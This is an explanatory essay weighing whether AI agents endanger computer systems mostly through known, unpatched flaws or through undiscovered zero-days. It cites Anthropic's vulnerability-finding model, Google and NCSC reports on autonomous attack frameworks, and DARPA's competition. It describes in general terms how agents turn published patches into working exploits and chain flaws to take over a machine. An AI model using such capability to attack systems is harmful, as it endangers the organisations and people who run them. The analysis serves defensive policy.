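# Whether AI agents threaten computer systems mostly through known, unpatched flaws

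## Known flaws, unknown flaws and the question at issue

In computer security, an AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out a long technical task with little or no human direction. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) showed agents breaking into systems through published flaws, including some that open-source scanning tools failed to find. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model made by the AI company Anthropic could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

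Security researchers disagree about which of these abilities matters more. Attackers may use agents mainly against flaws that software makers have already announced and fixed, on the many machines whose owners have not installed the fix, or the worst damage may come through flaws that nobody has yet reported. The answer affects how companies should defend themselves, because installing updates quickly protects against announced flaws, but where no update exists, a company can only search for the flaw on its own or limit how far an intruder gets.

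### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software that lets someone do something the software's owner did not intend. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses a flaw to gain access or cause damage.

Suppose a small company makes Quillport, a program for sending large files. About 20,000 organisations run it on servers that anyone on the internet can reach. In 2012 one of the company's programmers writes a routine that mishandles certain unusual file names. The mistake does no harm, because another part of the program rejects such names first. In 2018 a colleague tidies the code and removes that check. The mistake is now a vulnerability, though nobody knows it. Carlini and colleagues describe a real flaw with a similar history. The error entered FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in 2003 and became a vulnerability when programmers reorganised the code in 2010.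 No test or review caught it until Anthropic's model found it in 2026.

On 2 March 2026 an independent researcher finds the Quillport flaw and tells the company privately. Researchers usually keep such a report quiet while the maker prepares a fix, and set a date after which they will publish anyway. Anthropic's limit for flaws its model finds is 90 days plus a further 45. The company confirms the report and reserves a CVE identifier, the public number that everyone will later use to refer to the flaw. Outsiders can't yet learn anything about the flaw from this number. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) describes a real example, a flaw in the Apache James mail server that received its identifier on 5 August 2017, more than ten weeks before the fix and the announcement appeared on 19 October.

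On 14 April the company releases a corrected version of Quillport and announces the flaw. Anyone who attacked through the flaw before then was using a zero-day, a flaw that has no fix yet, usually because the maker does not know about it. (The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to repair it.) From 14 April it is a known flaw, which specialists also call an n-day or one-day. A fix exists, but any system that has not installed it remains vulnerable.

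A week later, a criminal group enters a customer's network through the flaw in Quillport. An intruder's first way in is called initial access. The flaw's time-to-exploit is the seven days between the fix and the first known attack. This figure is negative when the attack comes before the fix. The US cybersecurity agency CISA may now add the flaw to its KEV catalog, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Defenders may also consult EPSS, a scoring system that estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days.

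Meanwhile the fix spreads slowly. A machine's patch lag is the time between the fix's release and its installation on that machine. Half of the 20,000 organisations have updated by 14 May, so the flaw has a half-life of 30 days. At the end of the year 1,500 servers still run the old version. Some belong to companies that have forgotten they own a copy, and others are inside equipment that its owners cannot easily take offline. The remedy is patch hygiene, which means knowing what one runs, installing fixes promptly and retiring what can no longer receive them.

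Few real flaws have such a complete record. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, gathered the public, machine-readable evidence on 3,758 flaws that attackers appear to have exploited. They found a disclosure date for 98% of the flaws and a dated fix for 15.7%, but they could not find the date the maker learned of the flaw for any of them. Most of the exploitation dates were the dates when a catalog listed the flaw, which can be long after the first attack.

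The results also depended heavily on how the sources labelled their entries. One data collector had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. When Bonhomme and Dulaunoy corrected that error, the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Any precise figure for how often attackers exploit flaws before a fix is available therefore warrants some suspicion, even if it comes from careful researchers.

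### Where the dividing line blurs

The Quillport company fixed and announced its flaw on one day. Other makers do not always manage this, or do not choose to.

Some flaws become public before a fix exists. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on automated software repair, notes that this happens in urgent cases or when the maker will not cooperate. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 365 flaws whose first recorded fix came after disclosure, by a median of 13.3 days. That probably overstates the real delay, because the first recorded fix is often one that a Linux distributor issued after the original developers had finished theirs. Until a fix exists, such a flaw is publicly known but still a zero-day for anyone attacked through it, because they had no fix to install.

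Open-source projects have the opposite difficulty, because their fixes are visible before users can install them. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) describes the process at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Developers add a fix to the public code, copy it into the versions awaiting release, ship the update and then announce the flaw, sometimes weeks later. There is still a gap between public code and release. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) put the median at 19 days across 18 recent Firefox fixes.

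During those days, ordinary users have no fix for such a flaw, but an attacker who reads the code has already been shown where it is. This interval used to be fairly safe because few people had the skill or patience to exploit it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, doubts that it still is. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) reports his account of a website that began to receive suspicious probes about ten minutes after developers shared a fix for discussion. Madhavapeddy took this as a sign of automated watchers. This is only one maintainer's observation, but it concerns the period that the usual vocabulary describes worst.

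Other flaws are known only to a single attacker. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group running an extortion campaign exploited a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of programs for running large companies, as early as 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle had a patch. Such flaws can stay secret for much longer. A 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, searched data from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, for 312 days on average. The volume of attacks rose after disclosure, in the most extreme case by a factor of about 100,000, so a flaw can harm far more victims once it is known than it did as a zero-day.

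Writers also use "zero-day" in different senses, which distorts comparisons. Charrier and colleagues, of Google's threat intelligence group, apply the word to a flaw that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was public. Carlini and colleagues apply it to any undiscovered flaw, whether or not an attacker has used it. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) applies it to flaws unknown to whoever runs the system, and acknowledges that usage varies between sources.

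Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days for 2025, all of them flaws that attackers had used. Carlini and colleagues reported that a few weeks of searching had turned up thousands of flaws that they expected to prove serious. Anthropic found those flaws and began reporting them to the people who could fix them, and how many an attacker would otherwise have found is unknown. The two counts therefore don't show that AI has multiplied the zero-day threat many times over. Google's definition suits breach records better, because those records describe attacks. "Undiscovered flaws" is a clearer name for the larger stock of weaknesses that nobody has reported.

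### What an agent can take over

An AI agent works in a loop. It observes the state of its task, chooses an action such as running a tool, and reasons about the result before choosing again, whereas a language model on its own answers a prompt and stops. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) give this definition in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers, and complain that researchers use the term loosely. Some mean one model with a few tools, while others mean a team of models with shared memory and separate roles. Agents also vary in autonomy. A person may pick the victim and leave the rest to the agent, or approve each step.

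For an intrusion that begins with a software flaw, somebody has to find the flaw, build an exploit, choose targets and, once inside, move through the network towards whatever is worth stealing or disabling. AI agents can now do at least part of each of these tasks.

Finding flaws was the AI ability that drew the most attention in 2026. Carlini and colleagues say that, for almost all the flaws it found, the model had no human help after an initial request. Exploit building has moved furthest from research into criminal use. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an attacker's system that turned newly published fixes into exploits and ran them without human involvement. Two months earlier, the group had reported seeing no fully autonomous attack system in use, according to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*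 (2026). Google has also described an attacker who planned to make wide use of a zero-day exploit that the company believes AI helped to develop. Attackers are therefore applying AI to both known and unknown flaws.

There is less evidence about the other stages. Riley mentions an attacker who used a modified agent platform to look for weaknesses in a wide range of organisations in Asia. Much of the public evidence about movement inside a network comes from tests. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings appear in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, tests models on simulated attacks with many steps.

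Xiao and colleagues point out that scarce expertise used to hold back exploit building more than any other step in attacks on known flaws, so automating that step could remove a barrier that once gave defenders time. They add that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection still take time and money. Skill at moving through a network helps an intruder whether they entered through a known flaw, a zero-day or a stolen password. If agents improve at this, intrusions of every sort become more harmful, but defenders learn little about which flaws to worry about.

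### Three readings of "mostly"

Whether the danger comes mostly from known flaws depends on what is measured. The simplest measure is the share of break-ins using a software flaw that use a known one. Another weights break-ins by harm, so that one that shuts down a hospital counts for more than a hundred that deface websites. A third is how much risk agents add to what human attackers were already doing, and through which flaws.

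The answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. In the year before attackers adopt agents, they break into 900 organisations through known flaws and 100 through zero-days. The average break-in costs $100,000 through a known flaw and $2 million through a zero-day, because the groups that hold zero-days save them for valuable victims. The next year, attackers have agents, and break-ins rise to 1,900 through known flaws and 120 through zero-days, while the average costs stay the same.

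| Measure | Known flaws | Zero-days | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions in the year with agents | 1,900 | 120 | Known flaws, 94% |
| Harm in the year with agents | $190 million | $240 million | Zero-days, 56% |
| Harm added since the year before | $100 million | $40 million | Known flaws, 71% |

All three rows describe the same events. A security manager at an ordinary firm might care most about the top row and an insurer about total harm, but somebody deciding what to do about AI in particular needs the bottom row. The result in that row can easily be reversed. If agents had instead raised the break-ins to 1,000 through known flaws and 200 through zero-days, known flaws would still account for 83% of intrusions, but zero-days would account for 95% of the added harm. A breach report showing that most intruders use old flaws is consistent with either case.

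Added risk is also the hardest of these quantities to measure, because it requires a guess at what attackers would have done without agents. Counts of discovered flaws are not enough to measure it. The Next Web reported that Oracle's July 2026 update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft fixed a record 622 in the same month and credited AI discovery for the increase. But after examining the 495 exploited flaws it logged in the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck judged AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". In September, however, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

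The debate has settled into three positions. Some argue that known flaws are the main threat, because every published fix guides attackers to a hole that many machines still have. Riley reports that Google's analysts think attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for zero-days. Others argue that undiscovered flaws are the main threat, because agents can find in bulk what decades of human review missed, and installing updates promptly cannot close a hole that has no update. A third group thinks the distinction is becoming less useful, because an agent may need only a rumour of a flaw to find it before the fix is released. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes Madhavapeddy, who discovered this in an experiment with his own agents.

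## The case that known flaws carry most of the risk

People who investigate break-ins provide much of the support for the view that known flaws carry most of the risk. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, as saying that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale".

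The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations defend their networks, gave a similar account on 24 November 2026. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* is about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI models through an attack. Developers first built them for red teaming, in which a company pays people to test its systems by attacking them. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses involved were new. The NCSC found that the frameworks gave attackers no abilities that a typical attacker didn't already have, but worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from failure immediately and cost little to run. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything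 the agency had seen.

The NCSC, however, uses "weaknesses" to mean more than software flaws. Its examples include a forgotten key (a credential left where an intruder could find it) and an unprotected API (an interface through which programs exchange data). Google's analysts likewise mention both stolen passwords and unpatched systems when describing these intrusions, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). A software update cannot recover a leaked password. The two organisations' accounts are therefore good evidence that attackers seldom need new flaws, but weaker evidence that they get in mainly through unpatched ones.

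Investigators also learn only about the attacks somebody notices. Both Google and the NCSC describe the current frameworks as noisy and fairly easy to detect. A careful spy with a zero-day is much harder to catch, so investigators' reports probably undercount such attacks.

### From a published fix to a cheap attack

Attackers can use a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Suppose that Quillport, the invented file-transfer program, has 600,000 lines of code and that the company's fix changes 30 of them. Before the fix, an attacker would have had to search the whole program without knowing whether it contained a usable flaw. Afterwards, the attacker knows that a flaw exists, roughly where it is and, from the company's announcement, what kind of mistake caused it.

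Google argues, as Riley explains it, that attackers may get more from using language models on known flaws than from hunting for zero-days, because the source material for a patched flaw is finite. Faisal (2026), in *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*, describes this material as code changes, release notes and public research, all of which language models read well.

A zero-day has the advantage of working on every installation. An attacker with a Quillport zero-day could have entered any of the 20,000 servers, while someone using the published flaw at the end of the year would find only 1,500 still vulnerable. At that point the known flaw is the better choice only if the zero-day would have taken more than 13 times as much work to find and exploit. But an attacker who has a working exploit the day after the fix can still reach nearly all 20,000. Because agents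 are fast, they can get almost the same reach from a known flaw as from a zero-day. Researchers using language models had working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software within a day of disclosure.

Google says only that attackers "may" find known flaws more efficient, and the caution is sensible because AI is reducing the effort needed both to discover new flaws and to work from a fix. Carlini and colleagues' thousands of suspected flaws suggest that searching a whole program takes less effort than it used to. If discovery gets easier faster than working from a fix does, known flaws lose some of their advantage.

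The argument also holds that agents reduce the skill needed to attack. Vulnerable systems were already plentiful, and attacks through known flaws were limited mainly by a shortage of the expertise that Xiao and colleagues described. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, quotes Google's report on the frameworks' "low barrier to entry, ease of integrating new exploits, and massive scaling potential".

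An exploit that is easy to produce may not work. Otto also reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the release, on 21 October 2026, of fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used to write many websites. Google thinks AI probably produced these supposed exploits, most of which did not work. An unskilled criminal gains nothing by downloading one that fails, but a system that can test its own drafts and discard the failures has to produce only one that works.

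### Victims once too small to be worth the time

If skill becomes cheap, attackers can profit from victims they used to ignore. An attack is worth making when its chance of success, *p*, times the value of success to the attacker, *V*, exceeds its cost, *c*. The break-even value is therefore *V* = *c*/*p*, which falls as *c* falls.

Suppose a skilled attacker's time costs $1,000 per target and one attempt in ten succeeds. The attacker then needs victims worth at least $10,000 to cover the cost. With an agent that costs $10 per target and succeeds half as often, any victim worth more than $200 is profitable. It becomes profitable to attack a dental practice that might pay $3,000 to recover its files, which was previously safe even with badly outdated software. Small organisations like this far outnumber large companies, so the number of possible victims rises steeply as the threshold falls.

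Martin reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned that the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit at scale weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated. Tolerating them was often reasonable, because a small firm with an old server could assume that nobody would spend two days breaking into it.

Prices give this argument some support. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed an attack on a simulated company network, built by the UK's AI Security Institute, at a median cost of $168. Nobody was defending the network and the institute had not planted a flaw in it, so the figure is a guide to the price of skilled work rather than a measure of attacks through known flaws. Criminals may pay less than the listed price. The NCSC mentions cheap open models and illegal resellers of access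 to commercial ones, and Matthews describes attackers who took over companies' cloud accounts and ran AI systems at the companies' expense, sometimes for more than $100,000 in a day.

There is also reason to expect this growth to come through known flaws. Every use of a zero-day risks revealing it, and once the software's maker can fix it, it becomes less valuable. An attacker who has one therefore has good reason to save it for a valuable target, such as a bank or a ministry. A published flaw is no longer secret, so an attacker loses little by trying it on everybody.

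The calculation leaves out the cost of turning access into money. Someone has to work out what a victim's data is worth, negotiate a ransom and launder the payment. If people still do this work, small victims may remain unprofitable however cheaply an agent gets in. The forecast that attackers will spread to small victims is well reasoned, but there is not much direct evidence yet that they have. Markovic cites an FBI alert about ARTEX, currently the most prominent of the frameworks, that lists finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy among the targets. The operator of exploit_agent, the automated system that Google found in November, seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had breached.

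### WannaCry and Metasploit

Attackers have had easy exploits for known flaws before, and two cases from before the age of AI agents turned out very differently.

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding payment to restore them. It spread through an exploit called EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published in April. Microsoft had released a fix on 14 March, 59 days before the attack, but WannaCry still reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

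The UK's National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 general practices. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true number at over 19,000. The health service's technology body had sent alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the fix, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so a fix was available for them. The damage would have been worse if a security researcher had not found a way to stop the program spreading that same day.

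H. D. Moore, an American security researcher, released Metasploit in 2003 as a free collection of exploits in a common format, so that people could run exploits without writing them. Critics feared that it would arm large numbers of unskilled attackers. Criminals did use it, but the general collapse of security that some had predicted did not follow, and Metasploit became a standard tool for professionals who test defences. This does not show that Metasploit was harmless, because nobody knows how many break-ins it made possible.

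Metasploit and WannaCry both used ready-made exploits for flaws that makers had usually fixed already. They differed most in how much human attention each victim required. Metasploit removed the work of writing an exploit, but a person still had to choose a target, pick a suitable exploit, deal with whatever went wrong and decide what to do once inside, so the number of attackers with time to spare still limited the number of attacks. WannaCry needed no operator after its release, because each infected computer searched for others and attacked them. The flaw it exploited was also unusually widespread. It was in the part of Windows that shares files across a network, and an attacker needed neither a password nor a mistake by the user.

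Defenders also benefited from Metasploit. They could run an exploit against their own systems to see whether a fix had worked, which also helped convince managers who doubted that an update was urgent. They had years to adjust, much longer than the hours that hospitals had when WannaCry hit them.

Agent frameworks resemble both Metasploit and WannaCry. Like Metasploit, they began as tools for testers, and defenders can use them too. But they do much of the choosing and troubleshooting that Metasploit left to people, which makes them more like WannaCry in this respect. An agent can also change its approach when a first attempt fails, while WannaCry had only one way of spreading. Those who see known flaws as the main threat can therefore argue that Metasploit did limited harm because human labour was scarce, and that agents are ending that shortage.

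The comparison with WannaCry has limits. A worm's victims supply the computers for its next attacks, so it can grow explosively at no cost to its author. The frameworks that Google and the NCSC describe run on models that someone has to pay for or steal. That makes them more like a large, cheap workforce than an epidemic, and they would produce a steady rise in break-ins across many different flaws, which is closer to the recent record. In September, Martin (2026) noted in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June without a comparable increase in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported a marked rise but gave no number.

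### Whether faster patching answers the threat

The main objection to this view is that organisations frightened by agents can fix known flaws sooner, but zero-days have no fix yet. If this is right, the danger from known flaws is large but temporary, while the danger from undiscovered flaws will remain. Otto also gives Google's count of 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025.

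The usual reply is that a fix helps only those who use it. WannaCry is good evidence, since organisations had still not installed the fix after two months, even though it was free and the warnings were explicit. Some could not have installed it themselves. The National Audit Office noted that equipment such as MRI scanners ran old versions of Windows that hospitals could not update, because the manufacturers controlled the software. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit longstanding weaknesses. A security team cannot reverse years of underinvestment when an urgent update arrives.

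*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published by the NCSC on 1 December 2026, asked organisations to patch their internet-facing systems within hours, not days, KBY Technologies reports. AI might help them do this, but David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake, but a hospital whose agent installs a faulty update may lose its patient records system for the day.

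Using AI to find flaws adds to the number that need patching. The Record reports an NCSC warning that decades of "technical debt", meaning outdated or insecure code that organisations have put off replacing, could lead to an unprecedented volume of updates as new tools expose the flaws in it. Once a researcher finds a flaw and the maker fixes it, it becomes a known flaw on every machine that does not receive the update. A successful effort to find and fix undiscovered flaws would therefore temporarily give attackers more known ones to use.

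The objection is still a good one for an organisation that installs updates quickly. A bank that installs every urgent update within hours has fixed most of the flaws this argument is about, and it has more reason to worry about flaws that have no fix.

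## The case that undiscovered flaws carry most of the risk

An attacker with a zero-day can break into even a bank that installs every update within hours. Such attacks used to be uncommon, because finding a usable flaw in well-tested software took rare skill and people who had one used it sparingly. Those who consider undiscovered flaws the greater danger expect agents to end this scarcity. Attackers could then use zero-days freely, against small victims as well as large ones, and organisations that patch well would lose much of their advantage over those that don't.

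### What would change if zero-days were plentiful

The break-even calculation for small victims also works for zero-days, with one more cost. Each attack has some chance, *q*, of revealing the flaw, and a revealed flaw costs *R* to replace. The victim must therefore be worth at least *V* = (*c* + *qR*)/*p*, so attackers have reason to save zero-days for banks and ministries only while *R* is high. Suppose an attack costs $10 (*c*), succeeds half the time (*p*) and has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the flaw (*q*). If a replacement costs $500,000, the attacker needs victims worth about $100,000. If agents bring the replacement cost down to $20,000, the attacker needs victims worth only about $4,000, which is not far above what the dental practice might pay.

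Installing fixes quickly would also protect less. Suppose two firms run the same program, and each year attackers exploit 20 known flaws in it, starting on the day each fix appears. The careful firm installs each fix after one day and the careless firm after 60. Attackers also have some zero-days, which they can each use for 30 days before a fix appears. The table adds up the days each flaw is open to attack in a year.

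| Flaws that attackers use in a year | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 known flaws and 2 zero-days | 82 flaw-days | 1,380 flaw-days |
| 20 known flaws and 40 zero-days | 1,260 flaw-days | 4,800 flaw-days |

With 40 zero-days, the careful firm's exposure is 15 times what it was, and 95% of it falls on days when there is no fix to install. The careless firm's exposure rises to only three and a half times its earlier level. The careful firm is still safer, but the careless firm now has about four times its exposure, down from about 17 times.

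Besides patching, well-defended organisations use other defences, many of which make an attack slow and tedious but not impossible. Carlini and colleagues expect such defences to weaken considerably, because a model works through tedious steps quickly. They still recommend defences that put up a hard barrier.

### What the AI Cyber Challenge measured

The better agents are at finding flaws, the more plentiful zero-days might become. The US defence research agency DARPA measured this ability on a large scale in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a study of the final by Cen Zhang and colleagues, reports that the finalists' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 53 tasks built from real open-source software. Each finalist had $85,000 for computing and $50,000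 for language models.

The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws in the code for teams to find. Most were based on past flaws but newly written, so that a model could not rely on a memorised answer. DARPA reported that the teams found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43, at about $152 per successful task. Zhang and colleagues count only 63 scored flaws, and DARPA's published success rates, 86% found and 68% fixed, fit that smaller total. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and fixed 25%.

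The teams also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. ARPA-H, the health research agency that helped run the competition, reports in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* that the teams supplied fixes for 11 of these. The software's own developers found and fixed one of the 18 at about the same time.

A team could prove it had found a flaw by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, which is much easier than breaking into a defended computer. The teams' systems were also fragile. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the teams' scores to stability, and one system stopped working after submitting more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

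### What Claude Mythos Preview found

Progress after the final was fast. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found more than 500 flaws in widely used open-source code. Two months later, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands. Unlike the final, Anthropic's search was not limited to a week or a fixed set of programs, so the three totals don't measure a rate of improvement. They do suggest that finding real flaws was no longer exceptional.

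Anthropic's method was simple compared with the systems in DARPA's final. Its researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model to find a flaw and left it to work. Many copies of the model ran in parallel, and another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. Carlini and colleagues focused on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because software tools can confirm these errors automatically.

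One target was OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. About 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed, so the total is a fairer measure of what the discovery cost. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, the video library, cost roughly $10,000.

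Even at these prices, $20,000 may not buy a way into a network. The OpenBSD flaw crashes computers without giving access to them, and Carlini and colleagues thought their 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit at all. FreeBSD, another operating system, is a better example for those who fear zero-days. With no human help after the first request, the model searched for several hours, found a 17-year-old flaw there, and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service.

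Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic published its account, so outsiders could check few of them. Anthropic did pay security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

### Project Glasswing's growing backlog

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on the day it described the model, giving about 50 organisations early access so they could search their own software before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

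Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were in fact high or critical. If the rest are similar, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 to developers, who had fixed 75.

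Later totals are much larger. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, Glasswing partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were rated high or critical. The company said the count was probably low because only some partners had answered its survey. Outsiders cannot check the partners' figures because most of the flaws are not public.

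The open-source figures are easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes them on a dashboard. The newest count dates from 2 November. The numbers of flaws reported and fixed for 22 May come from Coopersmith (2026), who quoted the dashboard at the time in the message *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws found by Anthropic's models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
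|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Developers had fixed 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November, but the number waiting for a fix had tripled. Some of the 4,458 reported flaws will turn out to be mistakes, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check.

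Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck sharply criticizes these numbers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings marks only 217 as fixed, although the dashboard counts 629. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, had judged 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, rejecting 19 and accepting six as minor flaws.

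Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also compared the severity ratings given by Anthropic's model and by the software's developers. Among flaws that both had rated, the model called 91.5% high or critical, and the developers only 51.3%. Agreement was much higher in April, at 89%, but the judges then were professionals Anthropic had hired. Developers usually know better than an outsider whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, so Anthropic's severity figures for open-source software are probably too high, perhaps by a factor of nearly two. Halving them would still leave a very large number of real flaws.

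### From a flaw to a working attack

Sceptics also object that finding a flaw is only the start of an attack, and Carlini and colleagues report that the model sometimes failed to exploit the flaws it found. After several thousand scans of Linux, it had found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but the system's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them. It also failed to produce a working exploit for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that separates cloud customers sharing a computer.

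Mythos Preview did better when it started with an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine. In nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to take full control of the machine. Its predecessor had almost never written a working exploit by itself. Mythos Preview wrote some exploits in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

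An attacker also needs only a small fraction of these flaws to be usable. Suppose one in 50 of the nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws could be used in a real attack. One company's search would then have found 78 zero-days, compared with the 90 that Google's analysts found attackers using in all of 2025. If the developers' stricter view of severity halved that number, 39 would remain. The one-in-50 rate is a guess, and nobody has published a measured rate, so the objection lowers the estimate by an unknown amount but doesn't refute the argument.

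### How long defenders keep their lead

So far, defenders have done most of the publicly known searching for undiscovered flaws. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join the first 50 in the project. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), Anthropic began scanning business customers' code in August with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, and giving them the results without access to the model. By October it was offering vetted security teams its models with fewer restrictions. The Hacker News reports that, in a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks, the safeguards stopped unapproved users at the first request every time.

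Those who fear zero-days reply that this kind of lead is short. When Anthropic announced its model in April, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar one for a small set of companies. In May, Anthropic predicted that many AI companies would soon have equally capable models, and said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

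In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic has not released the details that would let others judge. If he is right, the case that undiscovered flaws carry most of the risk is stronger, because attackers using ordinary models have had about the same ability all along. Anthropic makes a milder claim, that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws but miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting them.

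A lead in finding flaws also protects people only if developers fix what is found. Companies that search their own code have done this well. Besides Mozilla's 271 fixes, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product made more than 2,100 in its first three weeks. Open-source projects depend on volunteers, many of them overloaded, and most of the flaws found there still await repair. If an attacker's agent finds one of the 4,458 flaws before it is fixed, the attacker has a working zero-day, even though Anthropic found the flaw first.

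### How a zero-day becomes a known flaw

When a company releases a fix for a previously undiscovered flaw, the flaw becomes known. Suppose someone reports a flaw in Quillport, an invented program, to the company that makes it. While the company writes the fix, its customers' 20,000 servers are at risk only from somebody who finds the flaw independently or learns of the report.

The sharpest change comes when the company releases the fix, because every attacker can now learn about the flaw from it while almost none of the servers have installed it. Until then, at most a few attackers could use the flaw, such as a spy exploiting it as a zero-day, but they could use it on every server. From the day of the release, any competent attacker can use it on servers that haven't been updated, including criminals who could never have found it themselves. The number of vulnerable servers then shrinks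 as customers install the fix.

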